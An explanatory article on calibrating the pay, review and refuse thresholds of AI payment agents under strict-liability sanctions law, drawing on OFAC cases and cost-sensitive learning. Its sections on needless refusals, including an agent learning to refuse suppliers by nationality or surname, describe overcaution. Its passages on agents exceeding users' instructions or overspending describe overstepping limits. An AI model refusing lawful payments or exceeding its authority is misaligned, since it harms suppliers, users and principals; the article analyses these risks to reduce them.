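# Setting unequal error costs for AI agents that act under strict liability

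## Strict liability and software that can pay and sign

Strict liability is legal responsibility for an act or its result without proof that the actor intended it, knew of it or was careless. Under US sanctions law, for example, a company that pays a sanctioned party may owe a civil penalty even if nobody at the company knew, or had reason to know, that the payment was going to a sanctioned party.

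Rules of this kind now apply to payments that no person makes. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out through tool calls, which are instructions to other software. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes a typical purchase in which the user asks for a holiday in Argentina under a set price, and the agent searches, watches prices, goes through checkout and pays. Some payment models require the customer to confirm the purchase. Others use pre-funded wallets, from which an agent can spend up to a cap without approval for each payment. With such a wallet, nobody checks the payee before the commit step, the tool call that makes a payment or contract take effect.

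The principal is the person or firm for whom the agent acts and who answers for its acts. The agent can harm the principal by committing a prohibited act, such as paying a sanctioned party, or by making a needless refusal, which means declining or delaying something lawful that the principal wanted. A prohibited act can cost thousands of times as much as a needless refusal, so an agent that treats the two errors as equally bad will take the wrong risks.

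### One payment under three standards

Suppose an agent pays a $30,000 invoice from a supplier of machine parts. The supplier is on no sanctions list, but a month earlier a listed person bought 60% of its shares through a holding company. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, treats such a supplier as "blocked", meaning Americans may not deal with it and must freeze any of its property that they hold. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that any entity is blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the entity is not listed.

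Under an intent standard, a prosecutor would have to prove that the firm meant to pay a blocked party or knew it was doing so. Nobody had that intent or knowledge, so the firm would not be liable.

Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, so a court would examine the agent's checks. If the agent consulted the ownership records but they did not yet show the sale, the firm has a good defence. The court might well find the checks inadequate if the agent only compared the supplier's name with the list.

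The payment went out and the payee was a blocked party. Under strict liability, that makes the firm liable whether or not its agent searched the ownership records.

### Sanctions law when an agent makes the payment

Most OFAC sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Its penalty section, in the United States Code's *Penalties* (2023), makes it unlawful to violate a sanctions prohibition, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause a violation. The civil clause applies to any person who commits such an act and contains no condition about their state of mind. The criminal clause applies only to those who act "willfully" and carries up to 20 years in prison.

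The word "cause" extends the statute beyond American payers. In May 2026 OFAC (2026) announced a settlement with Adani Enterprises, an Indian company that had caused US banks to process its payments for gas from a trader in Dubai. OFAC concluded that red flags should have alerted the company to the gas's Iranian origin, so the company was not simply unlucky. But the case shows that a foreign principal cannot assume the statute doesn't apply to it if its agent's payments run through an American bank.

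Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, apply these rules to an agent that pays Iran's central bank in digital tokens while carrying out a routine instruction from a US company. Civil liability requires no knowledge or intent, even when no human is involved at the moment of payment. Criminal liability is harder to establish, but under the doctrine of wilful blindness, deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. A company that knows its agent deals with poorly vetted parties, and deliberately avoids screening them, could face prosecution. Keeping the agent uninformed therefore makes a prohibited payment more likely and can turn a civil matter into a criminal one.

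In traditional agency law, an agent consents to act for its principal, and whether a program can consent is an open question. Enzer and colleagues expect the authorities to set that question aside and decide who is responsible for a payment by looking at control, knowledge and benefit. Control covers who funded the wallet, who set the agent's permissions, who could sign and who could have stopped the transfer. Knowledge covers who had or could have had the screening results and other warning signs. Benefit covers who gained from the payment or from running the system.

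Practising lawyers, writing before any enforcement action over an agent's payment, expected the company that deploys the agent to be the most exposed on these criteria. They expected a wallet provider to be exposed if it signs transactions or could have screened them, and developers of code that nobody can alter or control to be less exposed. Civil liability does not depend on knowledge, but OFAC has discretion over whom to pursue and how severely, and awareness of the conduct is one of the factors it considers.

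OFAC's older policy on employees supports the same conclusion. While OFAC was drafting its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), a commenter asked it to declare that it would not attribute the acts of "rogue employees" to an organisation with a reasonable compliance programme. OFAC refused, saying that attribution would depend on the facts, including the employee's position, how long the conduct lasted and who else should have noticed it. Extending this policy to software is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because a firm chooses its agent's permissions and can withdraw them, and a program has no private motives for the firm to blame.

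British law reached a similar position more recently. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the UK Treasury, once had to show that a person knew or had reasonable cause to suspect a breach before it could impose a civil penalty. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026) explains that a 2022 Act removed that requirement and directed the Treasury to ignore what the person knew, suspected or believed. According to Ropes & Gray's *OFAC and OFSI Publish Joint Comparative Guidance on U.S. and UK Sanctions*, strict liability applies only to breaches after 15 June 2022. The change does not affect criminal offences. OFSI can also penalise a company's directors and managers, but only for a breach that they consented to, connived at or allowed through neglect.

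The two countries also prohibit somewhat different things. OFAC and OFSI's *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026) notes that OFSI has no equivalent of the broad American bans on dealing with a whole country. UK asset freezes, however, cover entities that a sanctioned person controls as well as those the person owns. An agent that checks only shareholdings, to apply the American 50 percent rule, could therefore miss a breach of UK sanctions.

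### Contracts and defective products

A signature binds the principal through contract law. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood) reports that 49 US states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law on electronic contracts. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to a record "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract between their principals even if no human knew what they did or read the terms. Contract law already judges a party's intention by its outward conduct, and the program's conduct counts as the principal's, so the rule doesn't depend on a theory of machine consent.

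Contract errors are sometimes reversible. Stern and Greenwood describe an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. The customer might escape the contract under the doctrine of mistake, for instance if the hotel had reason to know of the error, but only if the customer does not bear the risk of such mistakes. It is unsettled whether people take on that risk merely by using an agent. Section 10(2) of UETA also lets a customer undo a transaction if the agent offered no means to prevent or correct the error, and no contract term can remove that right. But the section protects individuals, so a firm whose own purchasing agent orders the wrong goods should not count on it. Correcting the contract later would also not erase a sanctions violation that the payment had already completed.

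The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, also imposes strict liability, but on the makers of defective products. Someone harmed by such a product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that the revision extends this rule to software and AI systems. In some circumstances it also lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the maker proves otherwise. The Directive does not cover pure economic loss, and Coyle gives the example of money lost solely through a payment error. A firm therefore cannot use the Directive to pass a sanctions penalty on to the company that built its agent, and would have to rely on its contract with that company.

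### The case for objective standards

Sanctions law imposed strict liability long before AI agents existed. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI gives lawmakers reason to use outward standards much more widely. Many legal rules make liability depend on what the actor intended. Current AI programs, they say, have no intentions in the human sense, so those rules might leave no one liable for the harm these programs cause.

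They propose two remedies. Where a rule requires intention, a court should presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human being, the people who design, maintain and use the program should have to meet a standard of reasonableness. Rules that are already stricter, including strict liability, should apply to AI just as they do to people, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with a program.

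The argument depends on why the law considers a person's state of mind at all. Ayres and Balkin give two reasons. One is respect for liberty, and the other is the concern that outward standards will "chill" lawful conduct, as when a speaker stays silent because a court might misjudge a harmless remark. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. The argument is right about the program but less complete about the firm behind it. A firm that faces strict liability will configure its agent to be cautious. In a payment system, this chilling takes the form of needless refusals, which leave lawful suppliers waiting for their money. A reasonableness standard limits the problem because a firm that has taken reasonable care is safe. Under strict liability, reasonable care does not protect the firm, so it must find the right amount of caution by comparing costs.

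The premise that AI lacks intentions is also disputed. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed their own strategies, and they list factors for deciding when a particular legal doctrine should treat AI conduct as intentional. They would still attribute that conduct to people rather than make the software a legal person. The dispute doesn't affect civil sanctions penalties, because intention is not part of the test, but it could matter for crimes that require wilfulness.

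### What follows for the design of an agent

Under strict liability, a firm is liable if its agent pays a blocked party, even if the agent weighed the evidence sensibly, concluded that the payee was almost certainly lawful and explained its reasoning clearly. A 2023 US Senate bill, which Ayres and Balkin cite, would have imposed strict liability for certain securities law violations except on those who took reasonable steps to prevent them. Sanctions law has no such exception. When OFAC decides how to respond to a violation, it may count a compliance programme and later repairs in the firm's favour, and it can close the case with a cautionary letter or no action.

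Precautions reduce a penalty when they work or when the firm can show that it checked them, as a case involving the online brokerage TradeStation illustrates. The company had two layers of software to keep out users in sanctioned places. One had stopped working on its mobile platform because it read the address of TradeStation's own American server instead of the customer's. In June 2021 an employee switched off the other layer for an update and forgot to switch it back on. Over almost a year, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades. OFAC (2026) settled the case for half of the base penalty. It gave credit for prompt repairs, the small share of trades involved, and the company's disclosure and cooperation, but none for the blocking software. TradeStation had also been careless, because it had no working test of its controls and overlooked the disappearance of its daily alerts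 for more than eight months, and OFAC counted both failures against it.

An agent's written reasoning is similarly limited in value. Enzer and colleagues recommend that agents pause at warning signs, record their analysis and pass some cases to a person, partly because enforcement authorities may treat the lack of such steps as evidence of poor controls. The record can help the firm after a violation, but only a correct decision before the commit step prevents one.

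Suppose, for illustration, that a US firm's agent handles 200,000 invoices a year and that about 1 payee in 10,000 is prohibited. A prohibited payment costs the firm $400,000, a needless refusal $50 and a review by a person $20. The cost ratio, which is the cost of a prohibited act divided by the cost of a needless refusal, is 8,000. If the invoices are spread evenly among payees, about 20 invoices a year go to prohibited payees. An agent that pays everything therefore costs the firm about $8 million a year, and one that refuses everything costs almost $10 million. Sending every invoice to a person costs $4 million, even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

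To do better, the agent has to tell risky payees from safe ones, and its estimates have to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 500 payees to which it gives a 1% chance of being prohibited, about 5 should be prohibited. If 15 are, the agent has understated the risk threefold. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that gave every payee the overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell risky payees from safe ones. Calibration still matters because, at these costs, misjudging a probability by orders of magnitude is expensive. A payment with a 1% chance of being prohibited carries an expected loss of $4,000, compared with $4 for one with a chance of 1 in 100,000.

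When the risk of paying is too high, the agent can abstain, which means holding the payment, refusing it or escalating the decision to a person. Abstaining usually avoids the prohibited act, but some ways of abstaining are themselves prohibited. If the firm already holds a deposit from a blocked supplier, OFAC's rules require it to freeze the money and report it within 10 business days. An agent that cancelled the deal and returned the deposit would be making a prohibited payment.

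## Estimating what each error costs

The $400,000 and $50 in the running example are invented, but a firm can estimate its own figures. The penalty is the easiest part to estimate, because OFAC publishes the method it uses to calculate penalties.

### From the legal maximum to a penalty

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act sets the maximum civil penalty for one violation at the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the transaction. OFAC (2025) raised the fixed sum to $377,700 in January 2025. Agencies normally adjust such sums for inflation every year, but White House budget director Vought (2026) told them in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 levels because a government shutdown had interrupted the price data. Other sanctions statutes have different maximums, such as $1,876,699 under the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act.

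Most penalties start from a lower figure, the base penalty, which depends on how serious the case is and who reported it. OFAC's (2009) guidelines list eleven general factors. Four carry the most weight in deciding whether a case is "egregious", or particularly serious: wilful or reckless conduct, the firm's awareness of what was happening, harm to the aims of the sanctions, and the firm's own characteristics, such as its size and record. OFAC particularly emphasises recklessness and awareness.

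A firm can lower the base penalty by reporting the violation itself, but OFAC must receive the report before any government agency discovers the violation, or at the same time. The report does not count as voluntary if a bank blocked or rejected the payment and notified OFAC as the rules require, even if the firm's report arrived first. Senior management must also have authorised the report, so a firm should not rely on a notice that its agent sends unprompted. OFAC opened an online portal for these reports in February 2026 and generally expects full details within 180 days, according to Orrick's *OFAC launches voluntary self-disclosure portal for potential sanctions violations* (2026).

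For the $30,000 invoice from the supplier of machine parts, the base penalties are:

| | Firm disclosed it | Firm did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the payment: $15,000 | Schedule amount: $50,000 |
| Egregious | Half the maximum: $188,850 | The maximum: $377,700 |

The schedule amount is a fixed sum for each range of transaction values. For example, it is $1,000 for a transaction below $1,000, $10,000 for one from $1,000 to just under $10,000, and $50,000 for one from $25,000 to just under $50,000. OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022) changed the schedule, so a firm that makes payments of $100,000 or more should use the current figures instead of the 2009 text.

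OFAC then adjusts the base penalty. If the firm did not disclose the violation but cooperated substantially, OFAC generally takes off 25 to 40 percent. For a first violation, it generally takes off up to 25 percent. A compliance programme is one of the eleven factors, but not one of the four that weigh most in deciding whether a case is egregious, and the guidelines give no percentage for it. A firm should therefore plan on no discount for its controls. Very poor controls can raise the penalty, because OFAC may treat them as reckless.

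### What recent cases cost

The recent case closest to the running example involves a Californian freight forwarder with about a dozen employees. Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015* (2026) recounts how the company arranged the import of a $5,950 sugar-packing machine from a Chinese supplier on OFAC's list. The supplier had changed its name but kept its phone number and email address, which were both listed. Company policy required staff to check all three, but an employee checked only the new name. US customs officers detained the machine and named OFAC in their notice, but Pegasus still did not investigate. When OFAC sent a subpoena, the company certified that it had no relevant records and took six months to correct that answer.

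OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Pegasus lists four sanctions violations and six reporting violations. OFAC did not publish a breakdown of the $205,900 base penalty, but its standard amounts add up to that total. Three dealings at $10,000 and one at $1,000 make $31,000, and six months of incomplete answers at $29,150 a month make $174,900. If that reconstruction is right, about 85% of the base penalty came from incomplete answers to the subpoena. Searchable records of an agent's payments can therefore save a firm a lot of money even after a violation.

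Bank of America's case was much larger, but its average transaction, about $31,000, was close to the invoice in the example. The bank agreed in October 2026 to pay $11,662,930 for 475 apparent violations, or about $24,600 each. As Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026) explains, most of the payments went through blocked banks that an automated system had taken from a vendor's directory. Analysts wrongly cleared some of the alerts. A suppression rule released others because they matched alerts an analyst had cleared before. An agent that remembers past clearances could quickly repeat this error. The bank knew about the problem from March 2022 but ran only one narrow search for past violations, and OFAC did not reduce its base penalty.

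In an egregious case, the statutory maximum matters more. The Texan freight forwarder Fracht chartered a plane from a blocked Venezuelan airline in 2022. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2025), Fracht's own report did not count as voluntary because another US agency already knew of the violations. The base penalty was the statutory maximum of $2,147,700, which was twice Fracht's main payment of $885,000, plus $377,700 for a smaller payment of $110,000. OFAC then reduced it by a quarter, to the $1,610,775 in its *Settlement Agreement* (2025).

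The average settlement per violation varies widely. In OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), TradeStation, the brokerage whose location checks failed, agreed to pay $1,110,661, or about $2,300 per trade. An American who had helped manage Syrian property companies settled in February 2026 for $3,777,000, or $188,850 per violation (OFAC, 2026). Adani's $275 million settlement, which OFAC tied to 32 payments, averages about $8.6 million per payment. OFAC closes some cases with a letter and no penalty, so published settlements overstate what a typical violation costs.

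A common mistake is to use the statutory maximum as the expected cost. For the $30,000 invoice, the maximum is more than seven times the base penalty for an ordinary undisclosed violation and 25 times the base for a disclosed one. The error grows with the number of payments. The brokerage Interactive Brokers settled for $11.8 million in 2025, although the maximum could have exceeded $5 billion, according to JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* (2025).

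### Detection, lawyers and banks

A law-abiding principal should not multiply the penalty by the chance of being caught. With a 1 in 5 chance, a $50,000 penalty would shrink to $10,000, and the agent would accept more risk. The saving would come entirely from violations that the authorities never find. Doing so could also backfire, because OFAC asks whether a firm knew that its conduct was likely to break the law, and a design document with a discount for escaping detection would be damaging evidence. The firm should configure the agent as if OFAC learns of every violation. The finance department can still use a realistic chance of detection to decide how much cash to hold in reserve.

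The chance that a violation is discovered may be higher than a firm expects. Another US bank blocked one of Bank of America's payments about a month before Bank of America noticed that its own list was out of date. Customs officers found Pegasus's machine. Firms must also keep sanctions records for 10 years, which matches the time limit for bringing many cases, according to Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025), so a payment can lead to a case years later.

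The firm may properly count the other costs of a violation, including lawyers, a search through past payments and repairs to its controls. Its bank may restrict or close its accounts, which is unlikely after a single mistake but could stop the business from operating. Other regulators may act too. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* reports a separate penalty about a hundred times the size of the OFAC settlement, though it concerned much wider failings at the bank.

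The firm may also allow for the possibility that OFAC would impose no penalty if it knew all the facts. It should not deduct the profit on the prohibited deal from its estimate of the loss. Whether a firm should put a monetary value on violations at all is a separate question.

### What a needless refusal costs

The opposite mistake is to treat refusal as free, which makes refusing everything look like the best policy. If each needless refusal costs $50, needlessly refusing 1% of the firm's 200,000 invoices would cost about $100,000 a year.

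Much of the cost comes from delay. A held invoice can mean a late fee, a lost discount for prompt payment or a supplier who stops delivering. These sums can be large in commercial shipping. OFAC describes a delay in loading Fracht's cargo that led to a $110,000 late fee, about an eighth of the price of the charter. Some losses, such as a supplier's goodwill, don't appear on an invoice. Managers can estimate these losses in money by saying how many ordinary delays they would accept to avoid one of them. The benchmark UtilityBench also uses an approach based on comparing cases.

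False alarms also take staff attention away from real ones. When Bank of America moved to a new screening system and rescreened its customers, it got more alerts than its staff could handle. One of them concerned a business whose owner OFAC had sanctioned, and the account stayed open for 14 months after the sanctions took effect.

Refusals can hurt the people whom the software wrongly flags. In 2011 a Californian car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez after a credit report from TransUnion listed him as a potential match with a name on OFAC's list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a class of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. It held that the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could sue over the inaccurate alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because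 nobody outside the company had seen their alerts, so they had suffered no concrete harm. A jury had awarded each person in the class about $7,300, which an appeals court had cut to about $4,900.

The law behind those awards governs credit reporting, so a firm that merely holds its own payment would not normally owe such damages. The amounts still give a rough idea of how seriously a jury takes a false accusation. An agent can easily avoid spreading one by telling a supplier that a payment is awaiting checks without telling the supplier's bank or customers that the supplier may be under sanctions. A principal who wants a fair estimate should include harm to payees even when no court would make the firm pay for it.

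The harm is greater when a bank or a large buyer drops a whole category of customers or suppliers to avoid checking them one by one. Banks call this de-risking. Lawful charities and money-transfer businesses have lost their accounts this way, often because they work in countries where sanctions are common. An agent could do the same to a firm's suppliers if it learned to treat a nationality or a common surname as a reason to refuse.

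### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

A payment can also be lawful but wrong, as when an agent buys the wrong goods. The cost of that error depends partly on whether the principal can recover the money. In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card promptly. But under the rule's official commentary, a consumer who gives a card or code to someone, such as a relative, is fully liable for transfers that exceed the authority given, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If the same reasoning applies to software, a consumer who gives an agent access to an account will usually bear the loss from its overspending.

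In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which requires human approval for every purchase. Its terms leave deliveries and returns to merchants and preserve existing rights to dispute card payments, according to *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026). Wagman points out that those rights do not clearly cover a purchase that the user authorised and the merchant delivered, but that did not match the instructions. The loss could fall on the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company, and no rule determines which of them bears it.

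Banks may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer told it to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. At the same event, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Because this is a proposal, a firm should not count that money as recoverable in its estimates.

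Regulation E does not protect the firm in the running example, because it covers only accounts that people hold for personal or household purposes. For many business transfers, state law lets a bank treat a payment order as the customer's own if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. An agent with valid credentials will usually pass it. Enzer and colleagues recommend that firms use contracts to allocate the risk, for example by having one party promise to cover the other's losses. Such a promise does not change whom OFAC can penalise, and it covers losses only up to the amount that the party making it can pay.

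### Estimates for the running example

The table below gives low, middle and high estimates for one $30,000 invoice. The penalties are the base amounts from OFAC's method, and the other figures are illustrative assumptions that a firm should replace with its own.

| Cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OFAC penalty | $15,000 | $50,000 | $377,700 |
| Lawyers and search of past payments | $35,000 | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
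| Repairs to controls | $10,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Lost banking access | $0 | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total for a prohibited payment | $60,000 | $400,000 | $2,627,700 |
| Staff time | $10 | $15 | $100 |
| Late fees and lost discounts | $0 | $30 | $600 |
| Lost business | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Harm to the payee | $0 | $5 | $300 |
| Total for a needless refusal | $10 | $50 | $2,000 |
| Review by a person | $5 | $20 | $100 |

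The middle estimate for banking access is based on a 3% chance of a $5 million loss, and the high one on a 10% chance of a $10 million loss. The middle late fee is two days' interest at 1.5% a month, and the high figure is a lost 2% discount. The figure for harm to the payee is about $5,000, based on the reduced TransUnion award, and such harm is assumed to follow 1 refusal in 1,000 in the middle case and 6 in 100 in the high case. The middle total of $400,000 is close to the statutory maximum only by coincidence, since the penalty makes up an eighth of that total.

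In the three columns, a prohibited payment costs 6,000, 8,000 and about 1,300 times as much as a refusal. These ratios understate the uncertainty, because a firm with cheap violations may have expensive refusals, or the reverse. Combining the low total for a prohibited payment with the high total for a refusal gives a ratio of 30, and the opposite combination gives about 263,000. A firm should therefore test its agent's settings against several ratios. The cheapest way to narrow the range is to measure its own refusals, which happen often enough to study.

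The $400,000 estimate also depends on each prohibited payment leading to a separate case. If the agent paid one blocked supplier every month for a year, the base penalties would total $600,000, but the firm might face the other $350,000 of costs only once. The firm would then lose $950,000, or about $79,000 per payment. A firm whose agent is likely to pay the same blocked supplier repeatedly should estimate the cost per supplier as well as per payment.

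## Turning the costs into a rule for when to act

Once a firm has estimated what each error costs, it can calculate when its agent should pay. The standard method is to take the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of the action's possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. To apply it, the agent estimates the probability p that each invoice's payee is prohibited. Computer scientists study such rules in cost-sensitive learning, which deals with programs that learn from examples and whose errors differ in cost.

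### Choosing between paying and refusing

Suppose at first that the agent can only pay or refuse. Paying costs the firm $400,000 if the payee is prohibited and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is $400,000 × p. Refusing costs $50 if the payee is lawful, so its expected cost is $50 × (1 − p). The two are equal when

400,000p = 50(1 − p), which gives p = 50/400,050, or about 1 in 8,000.

This is the decision threshold, and the agent should refuse any payee whose probability of being prohibited is above it. For example, the agent should refuse a payee with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being prohibited, even though that payee is 99.98% likely to be lawful, because paying has an expected cost of $80.

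Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It is the extra cost of refusing a lawful payee instead of paying, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of paying a prohibited payee instead of refusing. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If wrongly paying costs 8,000 times as much as wrongly refusing, the threshold is 1/8,001.

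Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known dataset on German bank loans came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 for turning away a defaulter. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the applicant was, so the last two costs should be equal. The 1 was a missed profit that had been mixed with actual losses. A firm can make the same mistake if it counts a lost deal as a cost of refusing and the completed deal as a gain from paying.

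### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Most firms can also ask a person to check a payment. Chow's classic paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derives the best rule for a program that may decline to classify a case. This literature calls declining "rejection", so a rejected payment is one the agent passes to a person, not one it refuses to make. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule for errors that cost 1 and rejections that cost c, where c is less than a half. The program should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, that probability must be above 80%.

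In that version every error costs the same. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the thresholds for unequal errors, which depend on the cost of review divided by the cost of each error. In the running example, a review costs $20, and we assume for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Paying is cheaper than review when 400,000p is less than 20, so p must be below 1 in 20,000. Refusing is cheaper than review when 50(1 − p) is less than 20, so p must be above 0.6. The agent should ask a person when p is between those two values.

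| Probability that the payee is prohibited | Pay | Review | Refuse | Best action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $4 | $20 | $50 | Pay |
| 1 in 10,000 | $40 | $20 | $50 | Review |
| 1 in 100 | $4,000 | $20 | $49.50 | Review |
| 9 in 10 | $360,000 | $20 | $5 | Refuse |

Hu also gives the highest price at which review is worthwhile, which is the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. Here it is just under $50. If reviews cost more than that, the agent should choose between paying and refusing without review.

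A payment with no screening evidence has the overall probability of 1 in 10,000, so it should go to review. If no reviewer is available, the agent should pay it, because 1 in 10,000 is below the threshold of 1 in 8,000 for choosing between payment and refusal. The yearly costs of treating all invoices alike rank the three actions in the same order, at about $4 million for review, $8 million for payment and $10 million for refusal.

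The thresholds can also be expressed as amounts of evidence. To pay without a review, the agent needs evidence at least twice as common among lawful payees as among prohibited ones, which halves the odds that the payee is prohibited from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. To refuse without a review, it needs evidence about 15,000 times as common among prohibited payees as among lawful ones, which is far more than a matching surname provides.

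Screening saves money by letting the agent treat invoices differently. Suppose, again for illustration, that it sorts a year's invoices into three groups:

| Group | Invoices | Prohibited | Best action | Yearly cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Nothing suspicious | 180,000 | 1 | Pay | $400,000 |
| Some resemblance to a listed party | 19,990 | 10 | Review | $399,800 |
| Strong match | 10 | 9 | Refuse | $50 |

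The total is about $800,000, a fifth of the cost of reviewing everything. The firm would still expect to make one prohibited payment a year. If it cannot accept that, it needs a limit on total risk as well as a price for each violation.

### Costs that differ between payments

A single threshold is right only if every payment has the same costs. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) calculates a separate threshold for each bank transfer. In its model, missing a fraud costs the bank the amount transferred, and investigating costs a fixed fee whether or not there is fraud, so the threshold is the fee divided by the amount. If an investigation costs €10, the bank should investigate a €1,000 transfer when the chance of fraud is above 1%, but a €50 transfer only when it is above 20%.

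The payment amount matters much less for sanctions than for card fraud. Under OFAC's schedule, the base penalty is $49,000 lower for an $800 invoice than for a $30,000 one, but the other $350,000 in the estimate is the same for both. The agent should pay the smaller invoice without review only if the chance that the payment violates sanctions is below 1 in 17,550, compared with 1 in 20,000 for the larger one. Card-fraud systems can reasonably apply lighter checks to small payments, but a firm that did the same for sanctions would be taking a risk it had not accounted for.

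The cost of a refusal can vary more. Suppose an invoice is urgent, and refusing it would cost $2,000 instead of $50. If the agent can only pay or refuse, its threshold rises from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 200. If it can ask for a review, its threshold for paying without one stays at 1 in 20,000, because the cost of refusing doesn't affect the choice between paying and reviewing. The upper threshold, above which it should refuse without a review, rises from 0.6 to 0.99. Urgency is therefore a reason to review quickly instead of refusing, but not a reason to pay without a review.

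### Changing the training data or moving the threshold

Programs that learn to classify cases are usually built to maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. On this firm's invoices, a program could be 99.99% accurate by labeling every payee lawful. Elkan noted that a standard program for building decision trees often puts every case in the common class when the other class is rare.

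One remedy is to change the balance of the training examples. Elkan proved that to move the effective threshold from 0.5 to t, the developer must multiply the number of lawful examples by t/(1 − t). For the firm choosing between paying and refusing, this factor is 1/8,000. A year's records contain 199,980 lawful invoices, so the developer would keep 25 of them, alongside the 20 prohibited ones. Giving each lawful example a weight of 1/8,000 has the same aim but discards no examples.

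The other remedy is to train on the data as they are and apply the threshold to the resulting probabilities. Elkan recommended this because changing the balance of the training data had little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learned. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues later found support for this advice in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, which compared the approaches on nine real datasets. Applying costs at the decision stage generally worked better than training with them or doing both.

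One reasonable argument for training with the costs is that a model that can't be accurate everywhere should be accurate near the threshold, where its estimates change decisions. But the firm would have to retrain the model whenever its costs changed, while moving a threshold takes one edit. The firm's estimates of the cost of a prohibited payment already range from $60,000 to more than $2.6 million. These results also come from conventional classifiers, and training a language model with error penalties raises further problems.

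Charoenphakdee and colleagues offer a way to avoid estimating exact probabilities. The agent only has to know whether p is above or below each threshold, so a developer can train one classifier for each threshold. The decision is the same whether p is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500,000. But the firm lacks enough prohibited examples for a classifier to learn which cases fall above 1 in 20,000.

A developer who has already rebalanced the data must convert the probabilities back, and Elkan gives a formula for this too. If the training set was half lawful and half prohibited, a score of 90% corresponds to a real probability of only about 0.09%, and the 1 in 20,000 threshold corresponds to a score of about one third. The formula assumes that the training data differs from real cases only in the proportion that are prohibited. That would be false if the prohibited examples were mostly names copied from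 OFAC's list while the real danger came from unlisted companies that listed people own. The correction can also fail with random forests, which combine many decision trees. *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* (2024) reports that their corrected estimates of how common the rare class was depended on the model's settings and could be too high.

### Calibration at very small probabilities

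Höppner et al. and Vanderschueren et al. both point out that the method depends on calibration. A score that only ranks payees from least to most suspicious is not enough. But the most important decisions depend on probabilities near 1 in 20,000, where calibration is very hard to check.

Suppose an agent estimates that each of 1,000 payees has a 0.01% chance of being prohibited, and the firm later investigates all of them. If the estimate is right, there is a 90% chance that the firm finds no prohibited payee. If the true figure is 0.1%, the chance is still 37%. In practice the firm would not investigate them all, and it would record every undiscovered violation as a lawful payment.

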